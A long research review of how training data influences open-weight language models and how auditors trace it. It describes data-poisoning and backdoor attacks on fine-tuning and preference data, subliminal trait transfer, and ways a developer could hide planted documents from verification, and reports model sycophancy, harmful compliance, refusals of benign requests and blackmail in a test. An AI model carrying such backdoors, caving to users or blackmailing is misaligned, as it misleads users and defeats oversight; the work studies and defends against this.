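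State-coordinated text is hard to filter out, and users still expect an answer when they ask about a government. Adding independent reporting in the same language might work better than filtering. The experiments on AI behaviour make this plausible but don't test it, because there is much more competing text on political claims than on how an AI would act in an unusual situation.

Developers are also far better placed than outsiders to add text on this scale. The synthetic documents made up about 1% of the midtraining data. The same share of Olmo 3's midtraining mix would be a billion tokens. An outsider planting 50-token comments would need to get 20 million of them into that mix, which includes very few web pages.

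## Influence through instruction, preference and model-generated data

Post-training sets are far smaller than web corpora, so a few hundred planted examples make up a much larger share of them. Ai2 used 2.3 million examples for the supervised fine-tuning of Olmo 3 Think. If an outsider had planted 250 of them, they would have made up 0.011% of the set, more than 4,000 times the share that 250 pages would make up in Ai2's pool of web pages. Fine-tuning examples also show the model directly how to answer a user, whereas web pages only give it text to predict.

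Getting anything into these sets is harder because developers choose them source by source. Hu and colleagues note that attacks on them need access that ordinary web users don't have. Several groups of people do have that access.

### Who can contribute

| Contributor | What they control | What limits them |
|---|---|---|
| Paid annotators | Prompts, and which of two answers counts as better | They don't write the model's answers |
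| Chatbot users whose conversations developers reuse | Mostly prompts | Another model often writes new answers |
| Uploaders of public datasets | Prompts and answers | A developer has to choose the dataset |
| The developer of a teacher model, whose answers other models learn from | The style, opinions and errors of those answers | Other developers can filter the answers or change teacher |

People who upload data probably have the easiest opportunity to influence fine-tuning. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes fine-tuning as typically reliant on crowdsourcing and community contributions that are difficult to vet. *PoisonForge* (2026), a benchmark for data-poisoning attacks, assumes that someone slips poisoned examples into a public dataset. These make up about 1% of the dataset, which can be as few as ten examples.

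*OpenDataArena* (2025) reports that most new open post-training datasets rework older ones or collect answers from stronger models. In *Tracing the Roots*, Li, Shang and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to trace the sources of 83 popular datasets back through their documentation, producing a network of 430 datasets. One collection of mathematics problems was a direct source for 19 other datasets.

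Leaked test questions show that unwanted content travels along these links. The dataset Caco-1.3M contains 38% of the questions in the mathematics benchmark Omni-Math, although the dataset's makers never added the benchmark themselves. Poisoned examples could spread the same way, and a developer at the end of the chain might never have heard of the person who uploaded them. The network is probably incomplete, because the agents could find only documented sources.

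### Early attacks on instructions and preferences

Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, tested what a contributor to a public instruction set could do. They fine-tuned models of 770 million to 11 billion parameters on about 500 examples from each of ten sentiment and toxicity datasets. They poisoned five of the datasets to make the models classify any text that mentioned a certain name as positive, then tested the models on negative texts from 13 datasets not used in training.

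With enough poisoned examples, the models with 3 and 11 billion parameters got nearly all of these texts wrong, while their accuracy on ordinary texts didn't change. At 100 poisoned examples, roughly 2% of the total, the 3-billion-parameter model made more than twice as many of these errors as the smallest model. Some of the attacks used only correctly labelled examples, which would pass a manual check. Removing the examples that were hardest for the model to predict eliminated many of the poisoned ones, but also some good data.

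*Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) studies how a dishonest annotator can attack training from human feedback. In this training, people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning trains the assistant to write answers that the reward model scores highly. The dishonest annotator adds a trigger to harmful requests and marks the more harmful answer as better.

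Poisoning 0.5% of the comparisons, or 212 of them, was enough to corrupt the reward model. When the trigger was present, it preferred the harmless answer in only 44% of test pairs instead of 75%. Changing the assistant took far more poisoned data, about 5% or roughly 2,100 comparisons. The annotator can't write the assistant's answers during reinforcement learning, so the reward model's error has to be strong enough to push the assistant towards harmful answers. Fewer poisoned comparisons were needed when the models trained for more passes over the data, or when the attack covered only one harmful topic.

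Many developers, including Ai2, now use direct preference optimisation, which trains the assistant directly on the preference pairs, without a reward model. In one test, poisoning these pairs still gave an attacker only limited control. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) reports that when 10% of the pairs were poisoned, the attack succeeded 30% of the time in a small Pythia model and 7% of the time in a Qwen model. Both models had learned to prefer the planted answer in nearly all the poisoned pairs, but they didn't often write such answers to new prompts.

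### Larger models and small doses

Wan and colleagues found that larger models were easier to poison in one experiment but not in another, and they tested only three sizes. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2024), Bowen, Murphy and colleagues repeated the comparison with 24 open-weight models from eight families, ranging from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on 5,000 examples, of which 25 to 100 were harmful. In separate runs, the harmful examples showed a model complying with dangerous requests, criticising Joe Biden in the style of a partisan news host, or writing insecure code when the prompt gave a certain year.

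Larger models generally learned more of the harmful behaviour. The trend was statistically significant for dangerous requests and political bias but not for insecure code. If the regression used natural logarithms, it implies that a model ten times as large would score about 0.15 higher on the 0-to-1 scale for harmful compliance. But larger versions of Google's Gemma 2 learned less of the behaviour than smaller ones, possibly because the smallest was unusually vulnerable.

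These poison rates are far higher than an outsider could expect to achieve in a pretraining corpus, but they are plausible for a company that fine-tunes a model on a few thousand examples from a public repository. They can also occur without an attacker. The political examples represented a company that had unintentionally collected news articles leaning one way.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

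A developer can read 5,000 examples and remove the ones that attack a politician, but reading the data is less useful if the examples never mention the trait they pass on. In 2025 Alex Cloud and others reported that models can learn traits from such data, and called this subliminal learning. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* to find out how subliminal learning works.

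Researchers instruct a teacher model to love owls, for example, and have it continue sequences of numbers. They delete any output that mentions the trait, then fine-tune a student, a copy of the same model without the instruction, on 10,000 of the remaining sequences. When asked for its favourite animal, the student names the owl more often than it did before fine-tuning.

The effect occurs mainly when teacher and student start from the same weights, and the proposed mechanism explains why. A model turns each input into internal lists of numbers called activations. Let h(s, x) be the activations for prompt x under instruction s. The instruction to love owls shifts them by an average of

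v = mean over x of [h(owl instruction, x) − h(neutral instruction, x)].

This shift slightly changes which numbers the teacher writes. A student with the same weights can imitate those choices by learning a similar shift, which also makes it fond of owls. Removing the shift from the teacher while it wrote the numbers eliminated nearly all of the transfer. Another model represents owls by a different shift, so it can learn little from the numbers. Steering Olmo 3 with its own version of the shift made it worse at predicting Qwen's numbers.

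Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, think the effect is too fragile to be a dependable channel. LoRA is a cheap form of fine-tuning that leaves a model's weights W₀ fixed and trains two small matrices, A and B, so that the model uses

W = W₀ + (α/r)·B·A,

where r, the rank, limits how complex the change can be and α sets its strength. The effect grew with r, then shrank, and vanished when the team trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt. In one setting, a student named the wolf in 50.4% of answers under the system prompt it had trained with, but in 12.9% without a system prompt. The original model's rate was 8.9%.

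Blank, Bhatia and colleagues also found subliminal learning only with low-rank training such as LoRA. The danger is therefore probably greatest for people who adapt open-weight models with these methods, especially if they train on answers from a model with the same starting weights. Cloud's team found the effect in OpenAI models trained through the company's fine-tuning service, but OpenAI does not disclose how that service trains them.

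The trait can outlast several rounds of copying. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained a chain of ten Qwen models, each a fresh copy that learned from numbers generated by the previous one. The first student mentioned owls in 55.6% of answers about animals and the tenth in 21.1%, while the original model never mentioned them. Two of the three teachers were chosen because much of their output passed the filter, so the trait might fade faster in a typical chain. Without the default system prompt, the tenth students never mentioned owls, but their activations were still shifted in the teachers' direction. Failing to find a trait under one system prompt therefore doesn't show that it is gone.

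Other work has extended the effect beyond matching models and written examples. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) passed a hidden sentiment between model families through ordinary-looking instruction data. The sentiment was not reliably removed by filtering, and its strength depended on how much of the data was poisoned. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a trait passed to a model through the scores that an AI judge gave the model's answers. No one has reported this happening with the Qwen model that Ai2 uses as a judge.

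Developers who hold the data have a possible defence. The instruction behind a dataset should make that dataset more probable than any other instruction would, so in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) search for the instruction s that minimises the average of −log p(y | x, s) over the prompts x and answers y. In 18 of 20 runs on number data, the recovered instruction named the right animal. The method also worked on real preference data selected to encourage sycophancy or misaligned behaviour. It requires the data, so someone with only the finished weights can't use it.

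### Sycophancy in Olmo 3

An unwanted trait has already entered a published model by a related route. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct, a chat model that Ai2 released alongside Olmo 3 Think. They asked it 1,000 factual questions that it could answer correctly, objected to each answer, and counted how often it switched to a wrong one. The rate was 12% after supervised fine-tuning and 32% after preference training.

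The preference data contains no examples of this behaviour. Only 4% of the roughly 260,000 examples have more than one turn. The user corrects a fact in 11 of these multi-turn examples, and the model does not abandon a correct answer in any of the 11.

The cause appears to be the choice of teachers. For about half the pairs, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters wrote the preferred answer and one with 0.6 billion wrote the rejected answer. The large model is 22.5 times as sycophantic as the small one. The student learns from the difference between their answers, which apparently includes a readiness to give in. Training on these pairs alone produced a sycophancy rate of 35%. Swapping the labels, so that the small model's answers were preferred, reduced the rate to 0.6%.

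The team also trained 15 versions of the student with different pairs of teachers. The log ratio of the two teachers' sycophancy rates, ln(s_C/s_R), explained 76% of the variation in the students' rates, where s_C is the rate of the teacher that wrote the preferred answers and s_R is the rate of the other. Removing up to 60,000 suspicious examples had little effect, which suggests the signal is spread thinly across the whole dataset.

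Qwen and Olmo don't share starting weights, so this effect differs from the one in the number experiments. It also involved no attacker. Ai2 paired the two Alibaba models because one writes better answers than the other, and Alibaba had no part in that choice. Measuring the teachers for unwanted traits first would probably have revealed the problem. Using a wider range of teachers also helps, since training only on the pairs that Ai2 had drawn from a pool of 23 models produced less than half the increase.

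### Restrictions required by law

A developer may also restrict a model because the law requires it. Chinese rules in force since August 2023 require generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and ban content that harms the nation's image. Companies must pass a security assessment before release, use lawful training data, and screen and retrain models to prevent illegal content.

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu compared four Chinese models (BaiChuan, ChatGLM, Ernie Bot and DeepSeek) with five American ones (two versions of Llama 2 and three GPT models). They took 145 questions about Chinese politics from lists of censored events, human rights reports and blocked Wikipedia pages, and asked each question in 100 separate conversations.

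When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. None of the American models refused more than 2.8% of the time. Error rates overlapped more, with 8% to 22% of the Chinese models' answers completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% of the American models'. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist who worked on nuclear weapons.

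Pan and Xu tested whether Chinese training text could explain the gap. If it did, the models should refuse much more often in Chinese than in English. They refused more often in Chinese, but the difference was much smaller than the one between Chinese and American models. The gap also narrowed on 30 less sensitive questions, which is hard to explain if the Chinese models were just weaker or more cautious in general. ChatGLM, which refused least of the four, was released before the rules took effect, though its academic origins could also explain its low refusal rate.

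The study is observational, so it can't prove that the rules caused the refusals. Pan and Xu queried the models through APIs, so some refusals could come from filters that a company runs around its model, which a downloaded copy of the weights would not include.

### Why the weights alone don't reveal the cause

Suppose a downloaded model leaves out a well-known protest when someone asks about a city's history. Censors may have removed reports of the protest before any crawler could collect them, or the developer may have excluded the sites that carried them. The post-training examples may have taught the model to avoid the subject, or they may have come from a teacher model that avoided it. Any of these would produce the same answer, and several could be true at once. In its account of a 2025 enforcement campaign, the Chinese regulator reports both that BaiChuan stopped using questionable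 data sources and that other companies improved their systems for blocking sensitive content.

Comparing the assistant with its base model can narrow this down. If the base model describes the protest and the assistant refuses to, post-training is the likely cause. But developers don't always release the base model. If neither model can describe the protest, the comparison can't show whether the developer filtered out the reports or never had them.

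Comparing models from different regions doesn't separate the causes either, because a developer's region affects both its data and its moderation rules, as *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* points out. Blank, Ying and colleagues could separate them much better with Olmo 3, because Ai2 had published a checkpoint after each training stage. They could see at which stage sycophancy rose and then repeat that stage with other teacher models.

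### What a fine-tuned model inherits

A company that adapts an open-weight model usually trains it on a narrow set of examples, such as its own customer conversations, and inherits the rest of the model's behaviour. Fine-tuning works best on behaviour that the new examples cover. Refusals seem fairly easy to change, since Bowen and colleagues needed at most 100 harmful examples to make many models more willing to comply with dangerous requests. A similar number of frank answers might remove many political refusals, but neither Bowen and colleagues nor Pan and Xu tested this.

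When fine-tuning replaces a refusal with an answer, the answer can only draw on what the model learned in training. If the training data never included reports of a protest, the fine-tuner has to know they are missing and supply them. Slocum and colleagues used 40,000 documents to teach a model a single false fact thoroughly, so filling many gaps could take a lot of text.

Backdoors are harder to remove because the fine-tuner doesn't know the trigger, and some survive clean post-training. Zhan and colleagues weakened backdoors by training on closely related tasks, but a company's customer conversations are unlikely to resemble the situation that triggers one.

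Restrictions can also appear on topics that nobody would think to test. DeepSeek refused to give Pan and Xu travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, possibly because of a nearby inscription praising Mao Zedong. If that refusal comes from the weights rather than a separate filter, a travel company that fine-tuned the model on hotel bookings could inherit it and not find out until a customer asked about the wall.

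## What outsiders can examine at each level of disclosure

A company that finds an unexplained refusal or slant in a downloaded model can trace it only as far as the developer's release allows. In a hypothetical case, an official inquiry blamed a dam failure on poor maintenance, but an assistant often tells users that a neighbouring country sabotaged the dam. To confirm a suspicion that someone planted the sabotage story in the training data, an auditor would have to show that the model trained on text containing the story, that this text caused the answers, and that someone published it to influence models.

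### Answers only

With only a chat window, the auditor can ask about the dam in several languages and wordings, put the same questions to other companies' models, and ask about other dam failures as a control. Waight and colleagues used comparisons like these to show that models describe China more favourably in Chinese. If the assistant blames saboteurs in 40% of its answers in the local language but only 5% in English, and answers accurately about other dams, then something has pushed it towards the sabotage story in the local language.

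When an assistant repeats a rumour, the cause could be planted text, but it could also be a web search at the time of the question, a hidden instruction from the company, or ordinary local newspapers that reported the rumour in good faith. Comparing the assistant with other models is of limited help. If assistants from several developers repeat the rumour, they may share a source such as Common Crawl, or one may have learned it from another's answers.

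### The weights

Anyone with the weights can run the model without a search tool or a hidden instruction. If the sabotage story persists, the model must have learned it in training.

A memorisation test, like the one DFRLab ran on an RT article, can identify some of the text a model was trained on. The auditor should choose passages that are hard to guess and run the same test on articles published after the model's training data ended. A long word-for-word continuation is strong evidence that the model was trained on the article or a copy of it. Failure to continue the passage is only weak evidence that it wasn't, because models memorise only a small part of their training data.

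Membership inference tests try to detect text that a model was trained on but can't reproduce. One such test measures the probability a model assigns to the least predictable tokens in a passage, which should be higher if the model was trained on that passage. *Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues, 2026) tried this on 1,000 real training samples with a 1.4-billion-parameter model. The p-value was 0.025, meaning that a model not trained on the samples would produce a result this strong about one time in 40. That is weak evidence from a thousand texts, and the paper cites earlier work in which such tests did little better than guessing.

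The auditor can also train a copy of the model further, as Waight and colleagues did with scripted news. If a few hundred sabotage articles can make a similar model repeat the story, the suspicion becomes more plausible. But this only tests what such articles can do, not whether the developer's data contained them.

A backdoor is harder to find, because the story would appear only after a trigger. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 125 trillion possible three-token triggers, too many to try. Researchers instead look for signs inside the network, and they usually test their tools on models in which they have planted a quirk themselves. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) compared quirks mixed into a model's normal preference training, where they affected between 1.2% and 2.4% of the examples, with quirks added afterwards by separate fine-tuning. It found that the results depend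 strongly on how the quirk was planted. A tool that finds quirks planted one way may miss those planted the other way, so a model may still have a backdoor even if a search finds nothing.

### A written summary of the data

Many developers describe their data without releasing it. *Contextual Confidence and Generative AI* (2023) objected that model cards, the short documents that accompany a release, tend to contain general claims about training data that nobody can verify, especially for the later stages.

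A summary is more useful if it names sources and dates. If it lists the Common Crawl snapshots the developer used, the auditor can search them for the sabotage pages. Pages that went online after the last snapshot can't have entered the training data through Common Crawl. If the snapshots contain the pages, the model may have trained on them, or the developer's filters may have removed them.

The summary also helps the auditor choose articles for the memorisation test, since there is little point in testing articles that no named source contains. Together, the summary and the test could show that the model trained on a particular sabotage article, but not how many sabotage articles or accurate ones it trained on.

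### Searching the training text

An auditor who has the corpus itself can count what it contains. Waight and colleagues found state-coordinated text by looking for shared five-word sequences, and Ceron and colleagues used language models to count documents by political stance. In the dam example, the auditor might find 900 pages that blame sabotage and 300 that report the inquiry. If 700 of the 900 appeared in the same month on previously unknown sites, a coordinated campaign is likely. Its target would still be uncertain, because the same pages could have been meant for voters or search engines.

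*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that highlights passages in a model's answer that also occur word for word in its training data, and shows the documents that contain them. For OLMo 2 32B Instruct, the tool searches the data from all stages of training, a total of 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens.

The search is fast because Ai2 built a sorted list of every position in the corpus in advance. The entries are ordered by the text that begins at each position, like words in a dictionary, except that the order is based on numbered tokens instead of letters. To find a passage, the software checks the middle of the list, discards the half that can't contain the passage, and repeats. About 42 halvings are enough for 4.6 trillion positions. If the full passage isn't in the corpus, the search ends where it would have been in the list, and one of the two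 neighbouring entries shares the longest possible opening with it. One lookup therefore finds the longest match from any given starting point.

OlmoTrace uses this lookup as follows:

1. It searches from every token in the answer and keeps the longest matches. A match can't run past the end of a sentence or line, and the tool drops any match that lies inside a longer one.
2. It multiplies together the frequencies of the tokens in each match and keeps the matches with the lowest products, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer. These tend to be long passages with unusual words.
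3. It fetches up to ten documents for each remaining match, choosing at random if there are more.
4. It merges overlapping matches and ranks the documents by how closely their words fit the question and answer.

The first three steps took about four and a half seconds for answers averaging 458 tokens. The documents are often only loosely relevant. A language model gave the top-ranked document an average score of 1.82 on a scale from 0 to 3.

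Liu and colleagues warn against treating these documents as the cause of an answer, or as evidence that it is true. Suppose the assistant writes that the dam "was destroyed in an act of sabotage". The tool might find those words in thousands of pages about bridges and pipelines, and would show ten of them at random. Even if it finds the phrase in an article about this dam, the model might have written the same sentence without that article, since it had hundreds of others to learn from.

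OlmoTrace can also miss the real source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested it on code whose variables and functions had been renamed. For snippets longer than 15 tokens, it scored 30 to 45 points lower than another method on a measure of how highly the true source ranked. Each new name breaks a long match into short pieces, which occur in many other documents.

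Synthetic rewriting should have the same effect on prose. When Ai2 had a language model turn Reddit posts into multiple-choice questions, few long sequences from the posts can have survived. If a developer rewrites the sabotage pages as encyclopedia entries, an exact search for text from the original articles will miss the entries, although a search for the dam's name would still find them. Publishing the original next to each rewritten page would largely solve this, except when a model writes from memory, because the source is then somewhere in that model's own training data.

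### What data attribution estimates

With data attribution, researchers try to measure cause directly by estimating how the model's behaviour would change if the developer removed a given training text and retrained the model. Retraining once per document would take far too much computation, so they use an approximation called an influence function.

Let L(q) be the model's prediction error on an answer q, and L(z) its error on a training text z. The gradient ∇L describes how the error changes as each parameter changes. Up to a scaling factor, the influence of z on q is

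I(z, q) = ∇L(q)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z).

The score is high when training on z would move the parameters in a direction that also makes q more likely. H, the Hessian, describes how the gradient changes as the parameters move. The score uses the inverse of H to correct for how the same push moves some combinations of parameters much further than others. A positive score means removing z should make the model worse at predicting q.

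For a model with 7 billion parameters, H has about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, so nobody computes it exactly. Approximations have made the method usable on large models. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) applied the method to OLMo 2 models of up to 32 billion parameters, but only to study the influence of their fine-tuning data. The formula also assumes that training has reached a minimum of the error, which is rarely true of language models.

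It is doubtful that this works well in practice, particularly for facts. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained small models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, then retrained them without the sentences that carried a certain grammatical pattern or fact. They kept the test questions that only the original models got right, so they knew which sentences had mattered. They then checked whether three kinds of influence function ranked those sentences in the top ten. For one grammatical pattern, up to 86% of the top ten were among the removed sentences. For facts, the highest share was 35% on one corpus and 26% on Wikipedia.

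The wrong hits were often related to the fact without stating it. In the Wikipedia model, 66% of one method's top sentences mentioned only one of the two names in a fact, such as Paris without France, and 19% mentioned both. An auditor using this method on the dam could expect it to return many pages about the dam or the neighbouring country that never mention sabotage.

If the 900 sabotage pages all tell the same story, removing any one would change almost nothing, so each could score near zero even if removing all 900 would end the false answers. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, fine-tuned models on invented facts so that they knew the true source of every answer. Repetition consistently made attribution worse, and so did distracting documents. They also found that the evidence usually sits in a small part of a document, and that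 averaging scores over the whole document obscures it. A planted sentence in a long comment thread would therefore be especially hard to trace.

### Tracing social reasoning to kinds of text

One way around noisy scores is to study kinds of documents instead of single documents. *Capability Provenance in Language Models* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026), a study led from Georgia Tech, takes this approach with the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. It examines which text supports social reasoning, the ability to interpret people's beliefs, feelings and intentions.

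A Georgia Tech team worked from a deduplicated corpus of about 1.26 billion documents. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* reports that the team sampled 5.68 million of these across 576 categories, each a combination of a topic and a format. They estimated each sampled document's influence on four benchmarks and combined the scores by category. Each category has nearly 10,000 sampled documents on average, so averaging their scores would reduce the noise about a hundredfold if the errors were independent.

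Answers on the social reasoning benchmark depended unusually heavily on literature, writing about social life, customer support and question-and-answer threads. Answers on the other three benchmarks, which covered scientific reasoning, scientific knowledge and even social-science knowledge, depended more on technical documentation and science writing.

To test whether the literature mattered, the team trained the finished model to forget, or "unlearn", the most influential documents in that category. Its social reasoning score fell further than when it unlearned random documents from the same category. Matlin and colleagues call this partial causal validation, which seems right because unlearning may damage a model in ways that leaving the documents out of training would not.

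The method suits broad abilities that draw on millions of pages. It would be nearly useless for the dam, because a sample of one document in 220 would contain only about four of the 900 sabotage pages.

### Dating a behaviour and retraining without the documents

Intermediate checkpoints let the auditor see when the model started producing the sabotage story. *Where do LLM values come from* uses such checkpoints to track how Olmo's values change during post-training. For pretraining, Ai2 released 1,707 checkpoints with its small Olmicro models, mostly saved every 1,000 training steps. If the story first appears between two checkpoints and the data order is known, the auditor can read what the model trained on in between. The timing is only a clue, because the model may have been learning the story for some time before it appeared in the answers.

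Retraining comes closest to proving that the sabotage pages caused the story. The auditor goes back to a checkpoint from before the first sabotage page, removes all 900 pages and repeats the training. For comparison, the auditor trains a second model with 900 other pages about dams removed instead. If the story disappears only when the sabotage pages are removed, and this holds over several runs, those pages caused it.

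If the story persisted after the pages were removed, however, that would not rule out their influence. When Sindlinger and colleagues removed every sentence that linked the two names in a fact, along with many sentences that mentioned only one, accuracy on facts that Wikipedia covers fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%. Models can produce correct answers from related text, and filters miss sentences that use another name. An assistant trained on text about other acts of sabotage by the same neighbour might blame it for the dam even without the 900 pages.

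Cost limits how often anyone can pretrain a model. The smallest Olmicro model takes about a day on a server with eight GPUs, and the largest, with 2.7 billion parameters, takes about a week on 16 such servers. An independent auditor would probably have to test the pages on a small model and hope that the result holds for a large one.

### Tracing unwanted behaviour to preference data

Post-training datasets are small enough for repeated retraining, and the clearest successes come from studying them. *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, a 2026 study by Goodfire, a company that investigates the inner workings of models, began with a fault in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2. The model refused certain harmful requests before preference training, but afterwards it often complied if the request included a formatting instruction, such as a word limit.

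The researchers took 150 requests for which the answer had changed from refusal to compliance. They recorded the model's activations for the old answer and for the new one. Subtracting the first from the second and averaging over the requests gave a vector b, which represents the change in behaviour. They did the same for each of 378,000 preference pairs, subtracting the rejected answer from the preferred one to get a vector d. Each pair's score was the cosine similarity

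(b · d) / (|b| · |d|),

which is close to 1 when the preferred answer differs from the rejected one in the same way that the new behaviour differs from the old. In the highest-scoring pairs, the preferred answer complied with an offensive request and the rejected one refused.

The researchers then changed the data and repeated the preference training.

| Change to the preference data | Reduction in harmful answers |
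|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 highest-scoring pairs | 63% |
| Swap the preferred and rejected answers in those pairs | 78% |
| Remove data from four of the 20 models that had written the answers | 84% |

Removing pairs did not harm general performance, but swapping them slightly lowered a mathematics score. Scoring the whole dataset cost about $30. An influence-function method and a language-model judge cost at least ten times as much and reduced the behaviour less, although both did better when the team removed only a few pairs. The retraining shows that the 30,000 pairs contributed to the fault as a group, but not that every pair did.

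Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, also from Goodfire, tried to predict such faults before training. They ran preference data through a model and used a sparse autoencoder to separate the model's activations into features that people can often name. They tested which features were significantly more common in preferred answers than in rejected ones. According to Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, these predictions explained about 90% of the variation in what the models later learned.

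Most of this work used Dolci, Olmo 3's preference data. Training on it made models more willing to answer harmful requests presented as fiction, and the team traced this to pairs whose preferred answer had accepted the fiction. It's unclear why Ai2 didn't catch these labels, but Ettinger and colleagues explain that a GPT model judged the answers for part of the data, so perhaps no person compared them.

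Bhalla and colleagues tested four fixes:

- removing the pairs, or the parts of them, that taught the behaviour;
- lowering the reward for it, from r to r − λs, where s measures how strongly an answer shows the behaviour and λ sets the size of the penalty;
- adding a prompt during training that asks for the behaviour, so that the model doesn't learn to show it unprompted;
- shifting the model's activations towards the behaviour during training, for the same reason.

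These fixes restored the refusals while keeping the gains in general ability. They only partly removed two other faults, made-up web links and flattery of people who asked nonsensical physics questions. The team also planted a fault. It rewrote the existing answers to 5% of the fine-tuning prompts to mention goblins, and for 5% of the preference prompts it generated new pairs in which only the preferred answer mentioned them. About half of the trained model's answers then mentioned goblins. The method found the cause, and the fixes greatly reduced the mentions.

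Ai2 presents this as tracing Olmo's behaviour, and the work did depend on Ai2 publishing the individual pairs, checkpoints and training recipes. But Goodfire mostly trained Llama models on the data, so the results are better evidence about Dolci than about Olmo 3.

### Behaviour with no visible source

These methods work best when the training examples that cause a behaviour resemble it. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied a version of Google's Gemini that had received only supervised fine-tuning. It had inherited two unwanted traits from the teacher model that wrote its training answers: confusion about dates, and blackmail in a contrived test. For each trait, replacing the teacher's answers to a small set of prompts with another model's removed the trait, but dropping those prompts did not. The teacher's remaining answers were apparently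 enough to pass the trait on.

*GhostBusters* (Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda) also finds that simple methods, such as asking a language model to judge each document, can work when the behaviour is obvious but perform poorly when the signal is faint and spread across a dataset. The paper's own method compares a poisoned dataset with a clean one and can identify the hidden trait. An auditor with only the suspect dataset would first have to obtain a clean version.

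In a more extreme case, Bouaziz and colleagues deliberately taught models to answer a secret prompt with a secret reply. Both were random strings, and neither appeared in the training data, so an auditor who searched the data for the reply would find nothing. The researchers instead planted text that changes a model's parameters in nearly the same direction as training on the secret prompt and reply would. Models trained from scratch on this data learned to give the reply, although the planted text made up less than 0.005% of the tokens, or under 500,000 out of 10 billion for the largest model.

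This is much less dangerous in practice than it sounds. The planted text is gibberish, and a standard quality classifier rated every sample as low. Making the text also required training a similar model first. The experiments taught models short random strings rather than a fluent story about a dam, and did not include post-training.

The same technique lets the owner of a dataset trace its use. The owner mixes such text into the dataset before publishing it, then gives a suspect model the secret prompt. If the model reveals its 20 most likely next tokens from a vocabulary of about 49,000, a randomly chosen token would be among them about once in 2,460 tries, and five in a row would be about once in 90 quadrillion. With four secrets, the largest model's result had a p-value of about 10⁻⁵⁵, compared with 0.025 for the membership test on ordinary text. The check works on any open-weight model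 and on closed models that list their most likely tokens. But it can't help owners who have already published their text, and a developer who filters for quality would probably delete the added text.

### Whether the published data is the real data

An auditor who searches a published corpus has to trust that the model trained on it and nothing else. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) describes how a developer could cheat by training first on privately scraped text and then on the approved dataset. Checking every step of the developer's record would expose this, but would mean repeating the whole training run.

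In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) looked for checks that need less computation. They assume that the developer gives a trusted auditor the data, the code and a series of checkpoints. The auditor repeats a few stretches of training and compares the weights from each with the developer's next checkpoint. Hardware introduces small random differences, so the weights never match exactly and the auditor has to allow some tolerance.

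A second check covers every stretch without any retraining. Models predict a text unusually well just after they have trained on it, and the advantage then fades. Choi and colleagues measure it for a document d and a checkpoint W as

M(d, W) = (average error on text the model has never seen) − (error on d).

If M doesn't jump at the checkpoint where the developer claims to have used d, the claim is probably false. The auditor needs to test only a small sample of documents from each stretch. In experiments with GPT-2 and the Pythia models, the effect was clearer in larger models.

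A developer might also invent a training history that ends at the right weights. To prevent this, the developer must commit in advance to a random seed that fixes the starting weights and data order. The checks can add as little as 1.3% to the computation needed for training. They caught all the practical attacks other researchers had published, but Choi and colleagues do not claim that the checks would catch every new one.

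They concede that any check that takes much less compute than full retraining is almost certain to miss a change to a few documents. This matters most for backdoors. The 250 documents that Souly and colleagues needed to plant one would be 0.000008% of the web documents in Olmo 3's pretraining mix, and a developer could leave them out of the published copy with little risk of detection. Similarly, if the developer found the 900 pages about the dam and deleted them from the release, the auditor's search would find no trace of the story, and the release would almost certainly pass the checks.

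## Whether publishing training data helps auditors more than attackers

Developers who publish a training corpus can leave out awkward pages, but most developers never publish one. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run mainly by researchers at Stanford, scores AI companies out of 100, with one point for each kind of information they disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, close to its starting level of 37 in 2023.

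Part of that fall comes from changes to the Index. The team revised the questions, making several harder, and added four companies, which averaged under 22 points. The nine companies rated in both years averaged about 49 in 2025. Still, seven of those nine scored lower than the year before, and Meta's score roughly halved. No 2026 edition seems to have appeared yet.

Training data was among the lowest-scoring subjects. Five of the 100 points concern the data's properties: its size, its languages, its subject matter, whether any third party can access it, and whether an outsider could replicate it. Companies earned 15% of these points on average, and eight of the thirteen earned none. They earned 31% of the points for explaining how they had acquired the data.

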